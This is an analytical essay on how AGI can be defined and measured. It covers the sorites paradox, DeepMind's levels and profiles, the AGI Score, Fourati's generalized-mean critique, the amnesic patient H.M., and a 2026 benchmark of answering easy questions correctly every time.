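"AGI" may also be a vague word like "tall", with clear cases on both sides and no exact boundary between them. Altman leaned towards this view in a 2024 interview. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time" and doubted that people would agree even on the year.

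### A series of slightly better systems

One way to test these views is to line up systems so that each is slightly better than the last. Real models come close to forming such a series. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scores 147.1, and o3-pro, from two months later, scores 147.5. GPT-5 follows at 150.0 and GPT-5 Pro at 150.3. Philosophers have argued about such series since antiquity, under the name of the sorites paradox (from the Greek for "heap"):

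1. StableLM 7B, a small model from April 2023 that scores 54, is not AGI.
2. If a system is not AGI, then a system half a point better is not AGI either.
3. Therefore no system at the end of a chain of half-point steps is AGI, however high it scores.

The conclusion can't be right, because the chain could end at a system that beats every expert at every mental task. Running the argument backwards from that system would imply that StableLM is an AGI. So something is wrong with the second premise.

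If AGI is a sharp threshold, one particular half-point step crosses it, and something important should happen there. The clearest break in Epoch's data is in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score had been rising by 6 points a year and has since risen by 14. One of those models, o1-mini, also scored nearly 7 points above the previous best. But Brockman, Huang and Agüera y Arcas all date AGI to some other time. AGI could still be a sharp threshold, because a combined index could hide a jump in a single ability, such as learning on the job, but supporters of that view need to say which ability they mean.

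If AGI is a chosen cut-off, choosing it makes the second premise false. But a system that passes and one that fails may then differ by less than any tester can measure. Epoch's 90% interval for o3-pro runs from 146 to 151, so a cut-off at 147.3 would separate it from o3 on almost no evidence. People accept a similarly arbitrary line for the age of adulthood because the law needs one, and contracts and forecasts about AGI need one too.

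Someone who thinks "AGI" is vague has to explain what is wrong with the second premise without saying where the line is, and philosophers have several ways to do this. Timothy Williamson defends epistemicism, the view that a line exists but nobody can find it because it depends on countless details of how people use the word. This keeps logic simple, but it is hard to believe of a term that is under thirty years old and whose users disagree about its meaning. Contextualists think the boundary shifts with the conversation and never falls between the two systems being compared. Degree theorists allow statements to be partly true. If a thousand steps separate a clear failure from a clear success, each instance of the second premise can be 99.9% true, and the small shortfalls add up to the full difference between failure and success.

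Kit Fine's supervaluationism is probably the most useful of these for AGI. On this account, a statement is true if it is true under every reasonable precise definition of the word, false if it is false under all of them, and neither otherwise. Every precise definition puts the line at some step, so the second premise is false as a general rule. But the step varies with the definition, so nobody can point to one step as the crossing.

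### Why a vague boundary still allows firm verdicts

Suppose that every reasonable definition of AGI requires a system to match the median member of some comparison group on most mental tasks. Suppose also that people disagree only about whether the group is typical adults or skilled professionals, and whether "most" means 80% or 95%. That makes four precise definitions. A pocket calculator fails all four and a system that outperforms 99% of professionals at every task passes all four, so neither verdict depends on which definition is chosen. A system that matches typical adults on 90% of tasks and professionals on 60% passes only the definition that requires matching typical adults on 80% of tasks, so whether it counts as AGI does depend on that choice.

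Even that choice has limits, since under all four definitions, anyone who counts this borderline system as AGI must also count every system that does at least as well on every task. Some reasons for the choice are also better than others. For example, a firm deciding whether to replace its accountants should compare the system with accountants.

The example works only if people agree on which definitions are reasonable, and often they don't. Agüera y Arcas is right that AGI came with the first language models only if a very low performance level is acceptable. Better measurement won't settle this dispute, because it is about what "AGI" should mean.

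Each system in the sorites series is simply better than the last, but a real new model may improve at coding and get worse at something else. Ranking two real systems may therefore require deciding how much each ability matters. This makes "AGI" vague about which mixture of abilities is enough, as well as how much of each is needed.

### DeepMind's levels

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to replace the single line with a set of levels. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, examined nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them:

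1. Judge what a system can do, not the process by which it does it.
2. Measure generality and performance separately.
3. Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.
4. Judge potential, not deployment. A system that could do a job counts even if no firm uses it.
5. Test on tasks that resemble what people do and value in real life.
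6. Describe the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

The second and sixth principles are the basis for a grid. Its rows are levels of performance, and its columns separate narrow systems, which do one task or a few, from general ones. Its examples date from 2023.

| Performance level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People working through an online platform |
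| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
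| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Not yet achieved |

"Skilled" here means having the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate in English. To place a system, a tester would give it a wide range of tasks, compare its results on each task with those of people skilled at it, and find the highest level the system reaches across the range.

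Morris and colleagues deliberately set no figure for how much of the range a system must cover. They expect "a very high percentage" but probably not all, since no person is good at everything either. They also say that testers can show that a system is not AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. These two statements are in tension, because one failure can't be decisive if some failures are allowed. A better reading is that failures count when they are common or important enough. The grid therefore defines performance fairly precisely but leaves generality vague.

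Performance can also depend on who uses the system. DALL-E 2, an image generator, drew better than most people, so Morris and colleagues rated it Expert in principle. They thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best images.

A separate scale for autonomy describes how people use a system. At level 0 a person does everything. At levels 1 to 5 the AI serves in turn as a tool, a consultant that helps when asked, a collaborator, an expert that leads while people guide it, and a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible but not mandatory, so a developer could build an AGI and let it act only as a consultant. This supports Chen and colleagues against the critics who require autonomy, at least if by autonomy they mean permission to act alone.

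### Does "emerging AGI" count as AGI?

The Decoder's *chatgpt is an emerging agi according to google deepmind* accurately reports the 2023 placement, but readers who accept every cell in the grid can still draw opposite conclusions from the headline. If "emerging" works like "red" in "red car", an emerging AGI is an AGI, and AGI has existed at the lowest level since 2023. But an emerging democracy may not be a democracy yet, and on that reading ChatGPT was on the way to AGI and had not reached it.

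Later work from DeepMind favours the stricter reading. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), which Legg co-wrote, uses "AGI" without qualification to mean the Competent level. It describes current models as already superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". The September 2025 revision of *Levels of AGI* still lists ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, but it dates that placement to September 2023, so it is a poor guide to recent models. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives the revision too much weight by treating it as a current verdict.

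After Astra's release, Legg thought it too early to declare AGI and kept to his forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report of his interview with the Financial Times. He also doubted that Astra met OpenAI's own definition. In October, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. In June he had said three to five years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Both men think that AGI is close but that nobody has reached it. The DeepMind Institute, which they help to lead, likewise introduces its work with the phrase "As we near AGI".

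They may not be waiting for the same thing, though. Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, which is a much stricter standard than matching the median person on most tasks. The DeepMind papers also take the median from different groups. Morris and colleagues use skilled adults. Genewein and colleagues use people in general, although they cite the Competent level as their standard. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system could do better at bookkeeping than the median adult but worse than the median person who knows how to keep books, so it could count as AGI under one paper's definition but not another's.

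### Generality depends on the tasks

Changing the tasks can alter the verdict as much as changing the people. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns this into a formal argument. He treats AGI as a relation between an agent, a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. The distribution specifies how often each task comes up. One of his nine axioms, breadth, requires that for a task drawn from the distribution

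P(score ≥ *θ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

where *θ* is the passing score and *δ* is the share of failures that the definition allows.

The proof of his first theorem uses an agent that does well on one task and badly on another, with the passing score set between the two results. The agent passes if the distribution consists only of the first task and fails if it consists only of the second. The agent is the same in both cases, so "this agent is AGI" has no truth value until someone specifies the tasks.

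Majumdar also argues that AGI is fragile, because "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can destroy it. His proof doesn't support that wording. It adds a task the agent fails, with enough weight to push the failure rate over the limit, and it assumes a change larger than *δ*. The size of the necessary change depends on the agent's margin. If the definition allows 5% failures and the agent fails 4% of tasks, moving just over one percentage point of weight from tasks it passes to tasks it fails is enough. If it fails 0.5%, the shift must exceed 4.5 points. Only systems near the line are fragile, as one would expect of a vague boundary.

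Majumdar's relativity result is correct, but it is less damaging than it sounds. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, yet police can still fine drivers for speeding because everyone knows the frame is the road. The tasks that people do for work or in daily life could serve as the frame for AGI. Some comparisons don't need a frame, because a system that does at least as well as another on every task also does at least as well on every distribution of tasks. The result does count against announcements of AGI that don't state the tasks.

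He adds that no computer program could correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is AGI. People can still gather evidence about a particular agent. If a system passes 300 tasks drawn at random from an agreed distribution without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that it fails fewer than 1% of tasks from that distribution.

A more ambitious reply is to include every task. Genewein and colleagues draw on a measure that Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. On this measure intelligence is a continuum, so they see no need for a precise AGI threshold. However, the weights still depend on the choice of programming language, because a task counts as simple if a short program can describe it. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the ranking of agents can depend entirely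 on that choice. Nobody can compute the measure exactly either, so although it gives a theoretical reason to treat intelligence as a matter of degree, it doesn't provide a way to grade Astra.

### Seventy to eighty per cent of what?

If AGI comes in degrees, people can estimate how much of it exists. Brockman gave an estimate in April 2026, five months before the Astra launch, when Kantrowitz asked him in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* whether he agreed with Huang that AGI had been achieved. Brockman said that current systems were superhuman at many tasks but still struggled with some very basic ones, and that where to draw the "cut line" was more a matter of feeling than of science. When Kantrowitz concluded that OpenAI wasn't there yet, Brockman replied, "I'd say I'm basically like 70-80% there."

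He probably meant 70 to 80% of the way to AGI, because he went on to say that "we're quite close" and that a little more would be enough under his own definition. He didn't say how he measured that progress. "I'm" could also mean that he was 70 to 80% convinced that a system was AGI, which would describe his confidence and not how far the system had come.

It could be abilities. A system that reaches human level in eight abilities out of ten has 80% of them, but that doesn't let it do 80% of jobs, because most jobs need several abilities at once. If each job needs five of the ten, chosen at random, the system has everything it needs for 56 of the 252 possible combinations, or 22%. (It might also be 80% of the way to human level in all ten, which is a different condition with the same headline number.)

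Counting tasks gives yet another answer. If an office has 100 tasks a month, 80 taking 15 minutes each and 20 taking four hours each, a system that does all the short ones completes 80% of the tasks but saves only 20 of the 100 hours. Later in the interview, Brockman said that the models of December 2025 had gone from doing about 20% of "your tasks" to about 80%. He was explaining why programmers had to reorganise their work, so this 80% is not evidence for his estimate of progress towards AGI.

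Progress could also be measured as a share of the work developers must do to reach AGI, and the last part of that work may be by far the largest. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If each further ten percentage points of ability required ten times as much effective compute, going from 80% to 100% would require a hundredfold increase. A project that is 80% complete by ability would then have reached only 1% of the compute it needs, but at the estimated growth rate it would finish in two years. How close 80% is to completion therefore depends on whether one measures ability, compute or time.

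By September Brockman believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, which, taken literally, would mean that the company had covered the last 20 to 30% of the way in five months. Nobody can check that rate or compare it with earlier ones, because nobody else knows what he was counting.

### A measure without a finishing line

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem because it has no 100%. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. As with Celsius, differences between scores are meaningful but percentages are not. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, a record. That is 24 points ahead of GPT-5, or 1.2 times the gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It does not mean Fable 5.2 is 16% more capable than GPT-5, since adding 1,000 to every score would leave the data just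 as accurate and shrink that figure to about 2%.

The index is therefore useful for some questions about progress. The trend since September 2024 predicted a score of about 168 for a record-setting model in mid-November, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range, about five months ahead of the trend. This suggests that progress has accelerated, though a single model is weak evidence. OpenAI's best score rose from 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March to 169 for Astra in September, so the company made rapid progress in the months around Brockman's two statements.

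None of these scores marks AGI. Epoch's table ranks models against one another and contains no human score, so it doesn't show where the median adult or professional would fall. Someone could say that AGI begins at 170, but would need a separate argument that people perform at that level on the same tests and that the tests cover enough of what people do.

### Whether AGI is worth using as a milestone

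The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that AGI need not be treated as a line to cross. A nuclear test is a milestone because the explosion is unmistakable and its consequences are immediate. They think AGI differs in both respects, because large effects do not suddenly follow at any level of capability. Firms have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators, which can take decades. They also argue that developers control what a system can do, while society still has a say in how much power to give it. On this view, an announcement of AGI would give a business or a government very little guidance on what to do next.

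Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption is strong for most of the economy but weaker where a result is useful as soon as someone has it. In mathematics, models went from a few Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis within a year, and no industry had to reorganise first. So steady gains in capability can have sudden effects in one field. But the example also supports their case, since those effects came without agreement that the models were AGI.

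In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues focus less on when AGI arrives than on how aiming at it affects research. They argue that the shared term creates an illusion of consensus among people with different goals, and that the word "general" lets them put off deciding which abilities are worth building and for whom. They recommend pursuing multiple, more specific goals. The three different medians in DeepMind's own papers are a small example of the problem. A defender could fairly answer that medicine gets along well with "health", which is at least as vague. But doctors mostly measure specific things, such as blood pressure and survival, and don't treat health as a milestone for medicine to reach.

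Todd argues that the human level is more than a convenient place to draw a line. A system with narrower abilities than a person remains a tool that makes workers more productive, while one that can do almost everything a person can could act independently, more like an addition to the workforce, and do the research that produces its successors. If that research greatly sped up progress, there would be a real change near the human level even on a smooth scale of ability. Genewein and colleagues take this possible feedback loop seriously, but think a series of large changes may be a better picture than a single step.

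The reply works only for the abilities that would cause the change, and a system might have those without being general. Todd accepts this, noting that an AI could be superb at scientific research and still unable to do most other jobs. He recommends more precise milestones, such as automating a company's coding, automating AI research, or doing most remote work at no more than the cost of a skilled person. These also have vague edges, but a company can find out whether it still needs its programmers without defining intelligence.

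## How to score partial achievement

Nobody could check Brockman's estimate of "70-80% there" because he didn't explain what he was counting. A published scoring rule makes such an estimate checkable by specifying which abilities count, how testers award points for them and how the points combine. Published rules can differ in each of these respects, and GPT-5 scores 57% under one and 24% under another.

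### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) takes the well-educated adult as its standard. To count as AGI, a system must at least equal such a person in both "versatility" (breadth) and "proficiency" (performance level). The 33 authors include Marcus, so they were not a group keen to announce AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests for people. Psychologists developed the theory through factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It has three layers: a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. Each of the ten abilities counts for 10% of the score, and a total of 100% means AGI.

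| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Everything from recognising letters to writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and changing it | 2 | 4 |
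| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Testers divide the ten points for each ability among narrower skills. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction (finding the rule behind some examples) is worth four points, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs are worth two each, and planning and adaptation are worth one each. GPT-5 lost two points for induction and the point for adaptation, which requires working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. Neither model got any points for memory storage, which a tester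 might check by asking a system to summarise the end of a story it read yesterday, or to apply a formatting standard discussed with the user earlier in the week.

Hendrycks and colleagues define the AGI Score with task descriptions and examples rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train for the exact questions, and the definition can stay in use after any single benchmark becomes outdated. Two graders may reach different totals, a drawback the authors accept.

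The human side of the comparison is weaker because Hendrycks and colleagues give no scores for actual people. Their 100% represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered everything on the list, rather than a typical graduate. Plenty of graduates would lose points on calculus or musical judgement, so 57% doesn't mean that GPT-5 was 57% as capable as an educated adult.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also raises the question of whether items written for people measure the same property in a machine. Recalling a short list of digits is a good test of a person's working memory because the person can no longer see the list. A language model still has the list in its input, so the full marks GPT-4 already had for working memory with text in 2023 may not show much.

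The total also depends on which abilities are included and how they are weighted. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 broad abilities from the research behind CHC theory. The list includes smell, touch and bodily movement, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors. Older versions of the theory also treated the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one ability. If the AGI Score did the same and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would get 61%. If storage instead counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, it would get 51%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable. A gap of a few points between two systems therefore means little. The large improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 doesn't depend on the weights,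 since GPT-4 would get only 28% under the first alternative and 24% under the second.

GPT-5's profile is out of date. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used their table in November. Apparently nobody has published an AGI Score for Astra or any other 2026 model, although these models are far stronger than GPT-5. By June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 162 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

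Under this rule, the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 can't raise newer systems' scores above GPT-5's, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. A model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would get the same ten points as a person who is good at calculus. A system that still scores zero for memory storage can't score more than 90% overall.

### Workarounds that hide a missing ability

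Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can use a system's strengths to hide its weaknesses, a practice they call "capability contortions". A model that keeps nothing from yesterday's conversation will seem to remember it if the software puts the whole conversation back into its input. This uses working memory in place of long-term storage. It works for a long document or a body of code, but it takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on tasks that build up weeks of material. Similarly, a search tool can improve the answers of a model that tends to invent facts, but the model is no better at recalling what it learned in training and still has no record of its own experience with a user.

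A tester who allows such workarounds may award points for an ability that the system lacks. According to *a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, this is why Hendrycks and colleagues switched off external tools for some tests, including those of long-term memory, where GPT-5's score of zero was therefore unsurprising. The post asks why they allowed chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Chain of thought also uses a strength, writing, to make up for a weakness in logic, and GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that would have used it for some answers. The post adds that a future AGI might combine several parts that are unimpressive separately, and that a tester who switched some of them off could fail it for no good reason.

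This objection is largely right, because Hendrycks and colleagues give no clear rule for telling a workaround from an ability. Expense can't be the rule, since almost everything about these models is expensive. A better criterion is whether the substitute does what the ability is for. If a user corrects an assistant once, in passing, and three months later the assistant applies the correction without a reminder, it has the ability the test is meant to measure, even if it keeps its memories in a text file. If it succeeds only when the file is short or the user mentions the right keyword, a test with a longer file and no keyword will expose the weakness. On this view, the right response to the warning is to set harder memory tests that still allow notes.

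### Letting strengths make up for weaknesses

The AGI Score is an ordinary average, so a system can offset ten points lost in memory with ten gained in mathematics. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects to this and changes how the total is calculated. He thinks general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area because the abilities depend on one another. Reasoning, for example, needs working memory, and learning needs long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest parts, warn that a total of 90% could hide a form of "amnesia", and recommend publishing the cognitive profile along with the total.

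He uses the generalized mean. If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities, each between 0 and 1, then

*M*(*p*) = [(*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* sets how far a high score can make up for a low one. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary arithmetic mean, and as *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula can't be used at *p* = 0, but as *p* gets close to 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. At *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the reciprocals. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. For two abilities scored at 100% and 25%, the arithmetic mean is 62.5%, the geometric mean 50%, the harmonic mean 40% and the minimum 25%.

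GPT-5's ten scores, in the order of the table, are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. They add up to 5.7, so the arithmetic mean is 57%. The geometric mean is zero because the memory storage score is zero, and the harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati avoids both problems by replacing any score below one millionth (0.0001%) with one millionth. The nine other scores multiply to about 0.0073. Multiplying this by one millionth and taking the tenth root gives about 15%. Fourati reports 16% because he worked from an earlier total of 58%.

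To avoid relying on a single exponent, he averages *M*(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

These numbers depend heavily on the tiny value that replaces the zero. Fourati describes it as a stability constant that can also represent the smallest competence a test can detect. But the AGI Score uses whole points, so the lowest memory storage score above zero is one point out of ten, or 10% of the ability. A zero therefore doesn't show that the true value is as low as a millionth. The next table gives the results for the current GPT-5 profile with Fourati's floor and with a floor of 1%, which is still well below what the test can detect.

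| Way of combining the scores | Fourati's figure | Current profile, floor 0.0001% | Current profile, floor 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 58% | 57% | 57% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 16% | 15% | 39% |
| *p* = −0.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Average over *p* from −1 to 1 | 24% | 23% | 36% |

Changing the floor, an arbitrary constant, raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 15% to 39% without any change in the model. A floor of 10% would raise it to 49%. This sensitivity also distorts comparisons between real systems. Under Fourati's floor, a model that went from no memory storage to 1% of the human standard would gain 23 points on the geometric mean. Going from 1% to 100% would add only 22 more.

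Fourati supports the 24% by noting that it is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of the test of unfamiliar puzzles, where GPT-5 Pro scored about 18%. This is weak evidence because the share of puzzles solved and an average over exponents have different units. The average also rises to 36% with a 1% floor, which is twice the puzzle result.

His demand for balance also has no obvious stopping point. He shows that if the weighted geometric mean replaces the ordinary one within each ability, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19%, because it failed to get the single point for adaptation. By the same method, a person who lost only the point for musical judgement would fall from 90% to 25% for auditory processing. The more finely a theory divides the mind, the more likely it is that a person or machine will score zero on some part.

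Still, Fourati is right that the arithmetic mean isn't neutral. It too makes a strong assumption about compensability, which is easy to miss because the calculation is so familiar. The right exponent depends on what the score is for. An average is reasonable for tracking overall improvement from one model to the next. Someone who wants to know whether a system could take over a job needs a rule that heavily penalizes missing anything the job requires.

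### A person who cannot form new memories

A few people have lost one ability almost completely and kept most of the others, so their cases can be used to test the demand that a general intelligence have every ability. The best-known is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. In 1953, an operation for epilepsy destroyed part of the hippocampus, which is needed to form lasting memories, on both sides of his brain.

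William Scoville and Brenda Milner described the case in 1957 in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*. At an examination in April 1955, H.M. gave the date as March 1953 and did not remember talking to another doctor just before he came into the room. Yet his IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation, and extensive testing found no deficits in perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. His IQ stayed at about that level for the rest of his life. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives scores of 116 at age 44 and 112 at 71 to 72.

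*Memory as Social Glue* describes a similar patient, K.C., who lost nearly all of his hippocampus in a motorcycle accident in 1981. He could no longer relive events from his past, but his general intellect, language and working memory were intact, and he kept most of the facts he had learned before the accident.

Suppose someone like H.M. scored 100% on nine of the ten abilities and 0% on memory storage. The AGI Score would be 90%, the geometric mean would be 25% with Fourati's floor, and the minimum would be zero. Fourati's averaged score would be about 38%, which is closer to GPT-5's 24% than to a healthy adult's 100%. That is far too low as a measure of whether this person has general intelligence. H.M. had a severe impairment and an above-average IQ, which counts against Fourati's argument that extreme imbalance goes with functional impairment rather than high general intelligence.

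One reply is that the IQ test missed H.M.'s memory problem because it didn't test whether he could recall on Tuesday what he had learned on Monday. That is true, and a good reason to include memory storage in a list of abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but his reasoning was still normal. Memory and other abilities may also be less separate than the early reports suggested. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* examines H.M.'s problems with language, and *Dynamic Hippocampal and Prefrontal Contributions to Memory Processes and Representations* argues that the boundary between memory and other kinds of thinking is blurred and that other abilities in such patients only "initially seemed" intact. This gives some support to Fourati's point about interdependence, but far too little to make H.M.'s reasoning a marginal case.

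Like people with Korsakoff's syndrome, H.M. was generally intelligent but couldn't do everything that most people can. Requiring every ability is therefore too strict a test of general intelligence. It is about right for testing whether a system can replace a healthy adult, which is what many people want to know when they ask about AGI. *Continual Learning*, a researcher's essay on the AGI Score, addresses this second question when it calls the zero for memory storage the missing piece of AGI.

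The comparison with H.M. also offers little support for calling GPT-5 an AGI. GPT-5's nine abilities other than memory storage average only 63%. H.M. had one profound deficit in an otherwise normal profile, while GPT-5 also had clear gaps in vision, working memory, retrieval and speed. The example could better support a case for Astra, but a defender would first need to show that the other gaps have closed.

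### DeepMind's profile

Partial achievement can be scored without a total. The protocol that Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026 produces only a cognitive profile across ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning and self-restraint), problem solving, and social cognition.

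Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, some easy for people and some hard. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen them in training, and an independent third party should audit the tasks and the results. Testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty.

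The human sample is the main improvement on the AGI Score. "Better than 63% of adults at planning" has a clear meaning, whereas a score of seven out of ten for reasoning depends on what the grader expected. The protocol also relies less on schooling. General knowledge, literacy and mathematics supplied 29 of GPT-5's 57 points on the AGI Score. In DeepMind's list, knowledge is only part of memory, and attention, metacognition and social cognition are separate faculties. GPT-5 could therefore look considerably weaker in this profile with the same abilities. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure speed separately from the ten faculties, because it depends partly on hardware.

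So far this is a plan, and the paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues considered the existing benchmarks insufficient, either because the questions are public or because whole areas have hardly any tests. In March, they also announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, where they saw the largest gaps. Those are five of the ten faculties, so nobody could have completed a profile for any model in March.

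### How many people are at human level?

A natural standard for human-level AI is to score above the human median on all ten faculties. Few people meet this standard, even though half of all people are above the median on any one faculty.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of the ten faculties has a correlation of 0.5, exactly 1 in 11 people will be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, the share would be 1 in 1,024, the same as the chance of tossing ten heads in a row.

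With a correlation of 0.5, each of a person's ten scores, measured from the median, is the sum of two equally variable parts, one shared by all ten scores and one specific to that faculty. A score is positive if the shared part is greater than the negative of the specific part, so all ten are positive only if the shared part is greater than all ten of those negatives. The shared part and the ten negatives are eleven independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest, and all ten scores are above the median one time in eleven.

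Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the median on one or more faculties "shows significant cognitive weaknesses". By that standard, at least ten people in eleven would also show such weaknesses under these assumptions. Burnell and colleagues also write that a system above the median on all ten can match at least 50% of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the people it matches differ from one faculty to the next. A system exactly at the median on everything would beat only one person in eleven on all ten faculties, and each of the others would beat it on at least one.

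"Human-level" can therefore mean either the middle of the human range on every faculty, which describes an unusually well-balanced person, or a profile that an ordinary person might have. With the same correlation of 0.5, half of all people would pass on all ten faculties if the minimum for each were set at about the 14th percentile. A definition modelled on an ordinary person could combine a low minimum like this with a requirement to reach the median on average.

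This weakens the objection that a system can't be AGI because it is below average at something, but extreme jaggedness still counts against it. Almost everyone is at about the 40th percentile in some ability, but hardly anyone without a neurological disorder gets full marks in mathematics while being unable to retain anything new.

### Getting it right every time

A profile that records only a system's average success rate can still hide failures. An accountant who gets 97% of additions right is not very good at addition. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark published in November, measured whether 18 models could answer easy questions correctly every time.

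The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family begins with a question that at least three out of four people solved, typically in about a minute, and that some model had got wrong at least once. One such question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The other three questions in each family change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

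From these attempts, Kelly and colleagues calculated ordinary accuracy on a single try and a much stricter score. The stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. If a model gets a question right on five of six attempts, its accuracy on that question is 83%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of those six attempts leave out the failed one, so its chance of four correct answers is 33%.

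| | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
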